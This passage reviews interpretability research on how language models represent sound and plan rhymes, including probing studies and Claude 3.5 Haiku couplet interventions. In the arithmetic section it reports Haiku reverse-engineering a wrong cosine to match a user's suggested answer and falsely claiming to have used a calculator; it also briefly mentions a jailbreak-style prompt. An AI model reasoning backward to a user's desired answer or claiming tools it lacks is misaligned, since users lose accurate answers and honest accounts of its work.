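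To test whether models use this direction, Kim and Lee invented 500 tokens. They drew a random embedding z that resembled those of real words, removed its component along d, and put back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z − (z · d) d + α d

The researchers placed each token in a Chinese sentence for the model to translate, and measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw". As α moved from the average for consonants to the average for vowels, "an" became more probable than "a" in all three models. The models had not been trained on these tokens, so they couldn't have memorised an article for them.

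However, Kim and Lee labelled the words by the articles that precede them in Wikipedia, so the direction might mean "takes *an*" rather than "starts with a vowel sound". This reading fits another of their results: moving along d had only weak and inconsistent effects when they asked the models directly whether the invented noun began with a vowel sound. A model that handles sound correctly in one task may not have the same information available in another, so claims about rhyming need separate evidence.

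### An attention head that promotes similar sounds

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe on the token embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict which of 44 English phonemes (speech sounds) a word contains. It predicted the right phonemes for about 96% of single-token words. The same kind of probe was right for 42% when trained on random embeddings, which contain no information about sound, so it can partly succeed by memorising words. The researchers do not report testing it on words left out of the training. The probe also ignores the order of sounds, so it would treat "tea" and "eat" as the same although they don't rhyme.

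The probe provides one direction in the embedding space for each phoneme. McLaughlin and colleagues used these directions to change a word's vowel. They asked the model for words that rhyme with a given word and altered that word's embedding E to

E_new = E + c(μ − ξ)

where ξ is the direction for the word's own vowel, μ is the direction for another vowel, and c sets the strength. For "leet", a larger c moved the model's predictions from words with the same vowel to words with the vowel of "let". The embedding therefore affects which rhyme the model chooses. This does not fully separate sound from spelling, because the direction for a vowel could also encode its usual letters, such as "ee". The vowels also interfere with one another. Moving "store" towards the vowel of "let" produced some words with the vowel of "leet" along the way.

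The researchers then used activation patching to find the components that carry this information to the answer. They ran the same prompt with two words that don't rhyme, such as "clean" and "track", where the model's top answers were "keen" and "back". They patched each component between the two runs and measured how much this changed the gap between the two answers' logits, on a scale where 1 is the full difference. One attention head in layer 12 scored 0.48. The next best component scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

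At the end of the prompt, this head attends to the word that needs a rhyme. McLaughlin and colleagues applied the logit lens to the head's output and found that it promotes tokens with similar sounds, so they call it a "phoneme mover head". Some of these tokens are in other scripts. For "clean", the head promotes a Hindi token pronounced "een", and for "plush", an Arabic token pronounced "sh". These tokens share no letters with the English words, so the head can't simply be copying spelling.

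The researchers checked 100 words by hand. They called the head's output coherent if five of its top ten tokens sounded like the rhyme. The output was coherent for 80 words, and for 55 of these the model had a correct rhyme among its ten likeliest next tokens. It never did so for the 18 words with incoherent output. (The published figures add up to 98.)

Ablation shows that the model can rhyme without this head. Two heads in layer 14 have nearly the same attention pattern as this one, and the model could still rhyme when any one of the three was left on. When the researchers switched off all three, the model stopped producing single-token rhymes and wrote them in two pieces, such as "l" and "ush" to rhyme with "plush". Only some of these were real rhymes. The model may then have been relying on spelling, since "plush" also ends in "ush".

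### A vowel chart without a mouth

Phoneticians arrange vowels on a chart by how far forward the tongue is and how open the mouth is. McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know whether Llama's vowels have a similar arrangement. They applied PCA to the phoneme mover head's output for 5,742 words and plotted the probe's vowel directions along the first two components.

Front vowels tended to fall on one side and back vowels on the other, with central vowels between them. Within each group, the vowels were mostly in order of openness. A few vowels were out of place, including the short "i" of "bit", and the researchers drew a modified vowel chart to fit them. A third component separated voiced consonants, which use the vocal cords, from their voiceless partners.

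The resemblance is weak evidence that the model has a human-like system of vowels, because English has few vowels and the researchers adjusted the chart after seeing the results. Spelling could also produce some of the order, since front vowels are often written with "e" and "i" and back vowels with "o" and "u". The researchers did not test whether the model uses the arrangement.

Kim and Lee provide better evidence that a model can use the difference between front and back vowels. The Turkish suffix for "in" or "at" contains "e" after a front vowel and "a" after a back one. Kim and Lee found a direction for this difference in a Turkish model, and moving invented tokens along it changed which suffix the model chose. They got similar results for the Korean object particle, which depends on whether the noun ends in a consonant, and for articles in Italian and French.

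### Separate vowel and consonant features in Qwen-3

A rhyme usually depends on a vowel and the consonants after it. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent these parts with separate features. One of their couplets rhymes "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Some features respond to the vowel in "-ayed" and others to the final "d", but no single feature represents the whole rhyme. The tokens that activate these features most are often pieces of words, and they may spell the same sound in several ways.

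This way of storing rhymes needs few features. The CMU dictionary has 15 vowels and 24 consonants, so 39 features could represent 360 endings made of one vowel and one consonant. Storing rhymes this way might also help explain why the models often get the vowel right and the consonant wrong, as when they rhyme "breath" with "tread". But poets use such half-rhymes too, so the models could have learned them from poems.

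To find rhyme features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen took the ten tokens that activate each feature most and applied three conditions:

- every token has fewer than five characters;
- no word appears more than five times;
- at least seven tokens start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant.

After manual inspection, the researchers judged that most of the features the rule selected were relevant to rhyme (high precision), but that it missed many other relevant features (moderate recall). The missed features remain active when researchers suppress the selected ones, so they may preserve the original rhyme.

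### Rhyme in Greek and Chinese

Rhyming in English doesn't guarantee the same ability in other languages. Modern Greek has six spellings for the sound "ee", and Greek rhymes fall into three types, according to which of the last three syllables has the stress. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhyme?*, asked eight models to name the type of rhyme in lines of Greek poetry, with and without written reasoning. These are the results for six of them:

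| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude 3.7 | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Large | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.1% | 7.7% |

According to the study, Claude 4.5 needs written reasoning to do its best, but it scored 53.8% without any. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), an earlier version of the study, reports that open models generally don't benefit from reasoning. This is true of the Llama models but not of Mistral Large.

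GPT-4o scored 7.7%, although guessing among three types should give about 33%. In the published outputs, many of the wrong answers are fragments such as "S", "MISS" or "THE", so the scoring program probably failed to find the model's answer. GPT-4o's large gain may therefore come partly from writing its answer in a form the program could read. The percentages also correspond to 26 test items rather than the 40 poems the paper describes, so one item changes a score by almost 4 points.

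Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina also asked three models to write Greek poems with a specified type of rhyme. A rule-based checker accepted less than 4% of the poems. Claude 3.7 reached an acceptance rate of 73.1% when the checker sent back corrections, for up to 15 attempts. Some of the rejected poems rhymed, but in a way the request ruled out. Others had errors of sound, such as stress on the wrong syllable.

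Chinese is a harder test of sound because its characters don't spell out their pronunciation. In *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026), models were generally better than people at converting characters to pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. They were much worse at recognising an idiom when other characters with the same sounds replaced the original ones. GPT-4o converted 99.6% of these disguised idioms to pinyin and recovered 94.6% of the idioms from pinyin. Combining the two steps would have solved about 94% of the disguised idioms, but GPT-4o solved only 61.8% without writing out the pinyin.

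Yue and colleagues also asked for sentences that rhyme with a given line on the last syllable, or on the last two:

| Model | Reasons in writing first | One syllable | Two syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 82.7% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 81.6% | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 83.0% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 97.0% | 84.8% |

Reasoning did not help every model. Qwen3-8B fell from 39.9% to 12.6% on one-syllable rhymes because it kept repeating itself. On a related task of comparing sounds, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote out the pinyin and compared it part by part, which can introduce errors from the spelling. For instance, it sometimes rhymed *qù* with *gǔ* because pinyin writes both vowels as "u" although they sound different.

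The gain on two-syllable rhymes may come from explicit planning as well as better access to sound. A model that reasons in writing can try several endings and choose one before it starts the sentence.

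## Predicting later words from hidden states

A model that chooses an ending without writing out its options would have to store the choice in its hidden states. The first researchers to look for such choices tested whether a probe on those states could predict words the model had not yet written. Their work from 2023 and 2024 is now mostly of historical interest, since it used small models and rarely tested whether the model's output depended on the information the probe found. It still matters because stricter definitions of planning are partly a response to it.

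### Up to four tokens ahead in GPT-J

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the hidden state at a single token in GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model from 2021, can be used to predict the tokens two, three and four places ahead. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model's next token is "New", and the test is whether "York" can also be predicted from the state at "in".

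The researchers used a linear probe. They also copied the hidden state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue from there. If the model writes "New York City", that one state contained enough information to produce the name. Ordinary prompts worked poorly, so the researchers replaced the words with ten vectors tuned to draw out the information.

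Predictions made with the tuned prompt were correct about 48% of the time for the token two places ahead, compared with 20% for a baseline based on how often pairs of tokens occur together. The middle layers gave the most accurate predictions, whereas the next token is easiest to read from the last layer.

Parts of the method favour a high score. To predict "York", the researchers added "New" to the text after the copied state, which gave this method information that the linear probes lacked. They also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which tend to be easy. Accuracy was 95% where the model was at least 90% confident of its next token, but 26% where its confidence was below 30%. Much of the success may therefore come from stock phrases, which a model can complete without planning. Multi-token names don't explain the success, because accuracy on them was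 slightly lower than overall, at 44%.

The method could also miss real plans. Nainani and Watts point out that earlier studies assume a fixed planning distance. A model might plan to end a line with "rabbit" without planning how many words come first, and a probe for the fourth token ahead would not detect that plan.

### Preparing for later tokens or leaving breadcrumbs

A hidden state can help predict later tokens even if the model didn't compute it for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes information that doesn't help predict the next token but will help later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information is also useful at later positions.

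Training can reward pre-caching through its adjustments to earlier positions. If ℓ_j is the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) at position j, and θ_i stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position i, the training signal is

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, and those with j > i improve later ones. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the later terms. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training does not optimize those states for later predictions. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

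They first built an artificial task that is very hard without pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

y_n = z_n Σ_(i=1…10) sin(10 x_(n−i)) + (1 − z_n) x_n

When the switch is 0, the model only has to copy the current number. When it is 1, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model does best if it computes each number's sine when the number arrives, before the sine is useful, and adds the sines up later. Otherwise it has to compute ten sines at once.

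| Probability p that the switch is 1 | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The losses are divided by p, and a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. The ordinary models learned the task, while the myopic ones mostly failed. Even when 90% of the sines would never be needed, ordinary training produced a model that computed them in advance.

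Linear probes confirmed this. After the first layer, a probe could recover the sine of the current number, but the sines of earlier numbers became recoverable only after the second layer. The probe could not have computed the sines from x on its own, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation over the numbers used.

Multiplication gave a similar result. Padding the numbers with extra zeros improved an ordinary model's accuracy but reduced a myopic model's. The ordinary model probably used the extra positions for calculation, although the zeros are trivial to predict.

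Ordinary text gave much weaker evidence of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the ordinary model gives the correct token about 13% more probability on a typical prediction. The myopic model still gets about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens. It is slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it can devote all its computation to the next token, but then falls behind. For small models, breadcrumbs therefore explain most of the useful information in earlier states.

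The gap grew with model size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It may understate the value of pre-caching, because the models started from checkpoints produced by ordinary training and may have kept some pre-caching from it. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for long-range preparation.

Pre-caching differs from planning. A model that stores a sine value for later use is pre-caching, but the value doesn't specify any later output. In backward planning, a representation of "rabbit" also helps predict the next token, so it could count as a breadcrumb. A small myopia gap therefore doesn't rule out backward planning.

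How far ahead hidden states carry information about later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' hidden states into a code and measured how much the code revealed about each later token. On strings from a formal grammar, the information faded steadily after the next few tokens, but on long path-finding problems the amount of information stayed comparatively high, even in models trained only to predict the next token. This makes sense because the first step of a path is right only if the remaining steps can reach the goal.

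### Reading traits of an answer from the prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fitted small nonlinear probes to the hidden states of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to look for traits of the whole answer. Their main experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions, which lack the chat training.

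| Trait | Task for the model | What the probe predicts | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general question | Number of tokens | – |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem step by step | Number of steps, up to 8 | – |
| Animal | Continue a story with a new animal character | One of 4 animals | 25% |
| Choice | Explain briefly, then pick an option | One of 5 options | 20% |
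| Correctness | Analyse a hard question, then answer | Right or wrong | 50% |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | Whether the verdict fits the facts | 50% |

The researchers left out answers that revealed the trait at the start, such as stories with the animal in the first two words. Predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the true ones in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. For the other four traits, the probes did better than guessing in both kinds of model. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test on Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first.

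Probes fitted to one dataset also worked on another of the same kind, though less well. Within each model family, larger models gave better results. When asked to estimate the lengths of their own answers, the chat models did much worse than the probes, so the information in a hidden state may not be available to the model when it answers a question about itself.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for the animal and for correctness at intervals during the answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an early outline, a stretch of more local writing and a final phase in which the plan becomes clearer. A simpler explanation for the late rise is that the words just before the animal often narrow down what it can be.

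In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues found that tokens where a text changes subject may encode information about the next paragraph. In 2025, Pochinkov decoded the topic of the paragraph that models were about to start by copying their hidden states into a separate prompt, much as Pal and colleagues had done.

### Why decoding a later word does not establish planning

Dong and colleagues define planning so that a successful probe is enough to show it. Hanna and Ameisen object that this definition is too broad. In their example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe at "4" might correctly predict that "10" will come three numbers later. But the model can write "10" by adding two to the "8" before it, without having represented "10" at "4".

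Answers to prompts can be predictable in a similar way. The models in Dong and colleagues' main experiments always picked their most likely token, so the prompt determined every trait of the answer, whether or not the model had computed it yet. If stories set near a pond usually include a frog, a probe can learn to predict "frog" from a representation of the pond. The model may select "frog" only when it reaches that word, based on the same pond representation.

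Random guessing is therefore too weak a baseline. A better one would predict the trait from the prompt's text alone, as Merzouk and colleagues did for answer length. When the trait is correctness, a probe that predicts a wrong answer may only have detected that the question is hard, which would not show that the model planned to answer incorrectly.

A probe does not establish that the model uses the information the probe reads, as Dai and Fan showed in their counting experiments. Even a representation that causes a later word may play no part in choosing the words before it.

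Dong and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say that whether these representations influence the answer, and how, still needs investigation.

### Swapping the state that predicts the animal

Hanna and Ameisen tested that influence for the animal stories. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked for one more sentence with a new animal. They kept only the stories with the four most common animals, which typically left 600 or more. Probes at the last token of the prompt worked well for Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, but F1 was below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

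They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. In every layer, they replaced the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt with the corresponding state from the second, then let the model write. This guarantees that the first new token is the one the second prompt would have produced. The substituted state can still affect later tokens through attention. If it held the choice of animal, the model should write the second prompt's animal.

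It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, which did not include Qwen3-32B. In more than 70% of cases the animal did not change. The replacement worked more often in Llama-3-8B, the one model Dong and colleagues had also tested, but still rarely.

The swap covered every layer, so the result can't be due to choosing the wrong layer or to a probe direction that missed part of the information. But the swap left other tokens unchanged. The model could have stored the animal at one of those, such as the end of the story's first sentence, and read it from there. It could also have worked out a suitable animal afresh from the story. The experiment shows that the state the probe reads usually doesn't determine the animal, but it doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere.

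Hanna and Ameisen also argue that the sentences show no sign of backward planning. In one story, Mia and her father are polishing a car, and the model continues with "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals can be small and curious, so the model could have produced those adjectives without planning for a fox. The argument is weaker for "a chatty parrot", from one of Dong and colleagues' stories, because "chatty" suits a parrot better than most animals. The sentence alone doesn't show whether the model chose the adjective to fit the parrot or the parrot to fit the adjective.

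The swap tested only one of the six traits. For length, the steering experiments of Merzouk and colleagues give some evidence of influence.

### What probes can still show

A successful probe shows that information about a later word or trait is available early, in a form that later layers or tokens could use. Planning is therefore possible, and researchers have a layer and a token at which to intervene. Probes can also be useful without any claim about planning. Dong and colleagues suggest using them to estimate how much computation an answer will need, or to catch a likely error before the model finishes writing.

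Probes are more informative when researchers can rule out simpler explanations, as Wu and colleagues did with random numbers and myopic training. Natural text rarely allows controls this strict. For couplets, researchers can at least check whether a probe predicts the rhyme word better than it predicts words equally far ahead in ordinary text. They can then change the hidden state and see whether the line changes too.

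## Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line

In a couplet, the natural hidden state to change is the one at the line break, before the model writes the second line. Lindsey and colleagues tried this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the couplet about the carrot. As with the Dallas prompt, they first computed an attribution graph, then tested it by intervening on the model.

The researchers had expected the model to improvise, looking for a word that both rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. But the graph showed that important parts of the computation happened at the line break, before the model wrote the next line.

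### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The graph leads back from the output "rabbit" to "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et". At the line break, these activate features for words that would complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features have positive edges to features at "starving", the last token before the rhyme, which make "rabbit" a more likely output. The full graph also has features for earlier sounds in the candidate words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

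Both candidates are active at once, so at the line break the model has narrowed down the ending but not settled on one word. It represents the candidates with the same features it uses for words it reads. For example, a feature for "green" that helps plan the ending of another poem is also active wherever "green" appears in ordinary text, even when it is misspelled.

Some features in the late layers make the chosen word less likely. One is active just before "rabbit" and lowers the probability of that token, but raises the probability of the word pieces "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often found such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure why they are so common.

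### Changing the last word

In the first set of interventions, the researchers kept the text up to "starving" fixed and changed features only at the line break. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound, and injected features for other words and sounds. These interventions strongly affected the probabilities of the final word. The words in between were the same in every run, so they can't have caused the change. This is the clearest evidence of forward planning, because a representation at the line break affects a word that comes seven words later.

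The researchers then repeated one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". It changed the final word only when they applied it at the line break. Suppression could have an effect only there, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features aren't active at other tokens. But researchers can inject "green" at any token, and injecting it near the end of the line had no effect, so the feature doesn't simply make the model write "green" next.

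The position test also covers only one poem, and its method may further limit what it shows. In their interventions, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights at their values from the original run. If Lindsey and colleagues did the same here, heads that normally attend to the line break would have kept attending to it, and not to a "green" feature at another token. The test would then show where the model normally reads its plan, but not whether it could use one stored elsewhere.

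### Changing the words that lead up to it

To look for backward planning, the researchers computed another graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features from the line break also appear in this graph, where they activate a group of comparison features that tend to be active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the ending "like a starving rabbit" became "a powerful habit".

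The grammar of the two versions makes this good evidence of planning. Hunger can be a habit, but it can only be like a rabbit. The line therefore needs "like" if it ends in "rabbit" but not if it ends in "habit", and "like" comes three words before "rabbit". A simpler explanation is that the "rabbit" features just make the line more about animals, which might explain "starving" but explains "like" less well.

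The researchers also let the model rewrite the entire second line, sampling 500 versions for each intervention. The model restructured the line so that its ending matched the intervention. With 500 samples, the estimated probability of each final word should be within about 4 percentage points of the true value.

The results for this couplet meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, because the representation of "rabbit" causes the model to write the word and to choose words that lead up to it. Other researchers have since given the same prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model.

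### Twenty-five other poems

Lindsey and colleagues then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, this probably means 35 of 50 injections, two per poem. With a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%.

These are some of the endings they published as successes:

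| Subject of the first line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | "a lone white rabbit" | "the meadow's verdant green" |
| Rain | "like a timid hare" | "wet and green" |
| Boxes of books | "hop and bounce like a rabbit" | "vibrant and green" |
| A bot named Claude | "chat like a rabbit" | "helpful and green" |

None of these lines rhymes with the first line of its poem, so the injected word overrode the rhyme. One ends with "hare" instead of "rabbit". The injected feature may represent the animal as well as the word, and it is unclear how strictly the researchers defined success.

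The examples are mixed evidence of backward planning. "Verdant" leads up to "green", and "lone white" to "rabbit". But "helpful and" doesn't lead up to "green" in any obvious way, and almost any line can end with "like a rabbit".

In Haiku, the injected word came at the end of the line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, injected words at the line break in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and they usually became the first word of the new line. Haiku's injected feature therefore seems to work as an ending rather than as the next word to write.

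An injection can show that the model is able to use a planned word, but not that it would have planned one by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They couldn't tell whether the transcoder lacked features for some planned words or the model sometimes improvised.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

The same paper describes a second case of working backward, in arithmetic. Haiku has to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. It can't compute this cosine directly, but the user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku then gives the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4. The correct cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which makes the answer about 3.8.

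In the attribution graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's answer. Features for "4" and "5" feed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which promote an answer starting with 8. The "5" comes partly from the question and partly from the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". In effect, the model divides the suggested answer by 5 to find a cosine that will produce that answer.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. Each time they changed the user's suggested answer, the model wrote reasoning that ended at the new suggestion. For comparison, they gave it a problem that requires the square root of 0.64, which it can compute. There, the suggestion did not change the result, although the model sometimes second-guessed itself.

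When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing. Lindsey and colleagues add that their method could have missed some computation.

This case is good evidence of working backward, because the later answer determines an earlier number. But the user supplied the target, whereas the model chose "rabbit" itself. The case also isn't evidence of forward planning, because once the model has written 0.8, it can get 4 by multiplying, without representing 4 in advance. The graph doesn't explain why the model attends to the suggestion. The researchers acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result.

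### How closely the transcoder follows the model

These graphs leave out part of the model. The largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with about 235 features active on a typical token. Such errors are one reason why the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts.

In a graph, error nodes represent what the features miss. An error node can activate features, but it has no label and no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace causes back past it. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and the graph can't show what caused the model to refuse.

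To measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, they take the absolute strength of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these strengths, the total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They use B to calculate two scores. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, counting only influence that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37, so the cross-layer design mainly improves the replacement score.

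Pruning the graph removes more of the explanation. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

The scores don't show whether the original model works the way the graph describes. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the model and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at predicting which effects will be large.

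They also made the same change in the model and in the replacement that the graph describes, then compared the results. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of it comes from the direction of the change rather than its size. Over more layers, the errors compound and the predicted size can become badly wrong, and larger dictionaries made this worse.

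A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify a process too much. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country for the model to fill in, a graph made with per-layer transcoders contains features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps into a few early features. Its graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model uses the longer process.

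The couplet findings based on changes in the words Haiku wrote are therefore stronger than those based on edges in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also consider effects on the model's output the most important test.

### What frozen attention and hand grouping leave out

The couplet graph uses frozen attention weights, so it doesn't show why attention heads at "starving" attend to the line break. That question matters for planning because the model has to retrieve the planned word at the right time.

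In other cases, the attention pattern is most of the explanation. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that it writes "B" because it attended to the option with that label, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year.

Freezing attention can also change the result of an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricks Haiku into starting to answer a harmful request. They switched off features that respond to the start of a new sentence. The model refused outright when attention was frozen, but continued to comply when the intervention could affect attention.

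Researchers have since started to fill this gap. The line-breaking study traced attention scores back to pairs of features, and in 2026 Neuronpedia announced an update on circuit tracing with attention.

The graphs also show only active features by default. If Haiku ruled out some rhymes by suppressing their features, those rhymes would not appear in the couplet graph. Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand, but they first have to suspect that it matters.

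The way researchers label and group features also adds uncertainty. Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically, but no method worked well enough for all the cases they wanted to explain. Features are often narrower than their labels suggest. For example, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They also mislabelled features in arithmetic, where labels are easier to check. They first thought that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5.

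The "rabbit" label may be similarly imprecise. But as in the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels before intervening, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

### How independent the interventions are

Some interventions agree with the graph by construction. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so the researchers have to choose a range of layers in which to change it. Changing its activity from a to a′ adds

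Δ_ℓ = (a′ − a) w_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ)

to the MLP output at each layer ℓ in that range. Here ℓ′ is the feature's own layer and w_dec is the vector it writes. In their method, constrained patching, the MLPs in the range don't react to the change. Its effects on features within the range must therefore match the direct effects in the graph, whatever the original model would have done.

In the layers after the range, the model's MLPs respond normally. The prediction can fail there because other mechanisms outweigh the predicted effect or because an indirect chain in the graph doesn't exist in the model. The words Haiku writes depend on these later layers, so the change from "rabbit" to "habit" is a real test of the prediction.

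The size of an effect is harder to interpret because Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find where a feature matters, but it makes the reported effect larger than it would be in a range chosen beforehand.

Many interventions are also stronger than anything the model does naturally. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject the synonym features at six times their normal activity, possibly because the features capture only part of the model's representation and that part has to be exaggerated. To suppress a feature, the researchers often set it to a negative value, which pushes the model away from "rabbit" as well as removing the plan.

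Jacopin points out that the published couplet results don't give the steering strength. In seven combinations of small open models and transcoders, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. The choice of feature mattered even more. In one combination, injecting one feature for a rhyme multiplied the target word's probability by 3.5, while injecting another for the same rhyme multiplied it by 33,860. The word still reached less than 1% because its original probability was tiny. Lindsey and colleagues chose the "green" and "rabbit" features by hand, so the 70% success rate might not hold for other words.

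"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism occurs in some contexts but not how common it is. The paper also predicts that better methods will replace cross-layer transcoders.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In 2026, another group at Anthropic tested the couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model, using a method that does not rely on transcoders or attribution graphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to translate hidden states into text and back. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes an explanation z in ordinary English. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average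 of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The explanations preserve 60–80% of the variance in the hidden states.

At the line break after "grab it", the explanation repeatedly mentions "rabbit" and also includes "habit". Anthropic presented this as showing that Opus 4.6 plans to end its rhyme with "rabbit". But the verbaliser is also a language model, so it could guess "rabbit" from any information in the hidden state about the carrot and the rhyme, even if Opus 4.6 had not planned to use that word.

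This is more likely because the verbaliser had practice in describing likely continuations. Before its main training, it learned from summaries of what a language model would use to predict the next part of a text. Its explanations also contain errors. The one for the couplet mentions a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that isn't in the prompt. The researchers advise readers to look for repeated themes rather than rely on details.

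They therefore tested the explanation by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into hidden states, and took the difference Δ. They then steered the model at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the hidden state's length. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped writing "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

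The researchers say steering worked only about half the time. Some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and fewer than 80% of the lines ended with either word. The added vector was at least half as long as the hidden state, so it may also have disrupted other information.

The result is evidence that information at the line break can affect the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it is weaker than the evidence for Haiku. The researchers steered only at the line break, so they didn't show that the position is special. The edit is also a poor test of backward planning, because a rabbit and a mouse are both animals and "like a" fits before either word. The model therefore has little reason to change the middle of the line.

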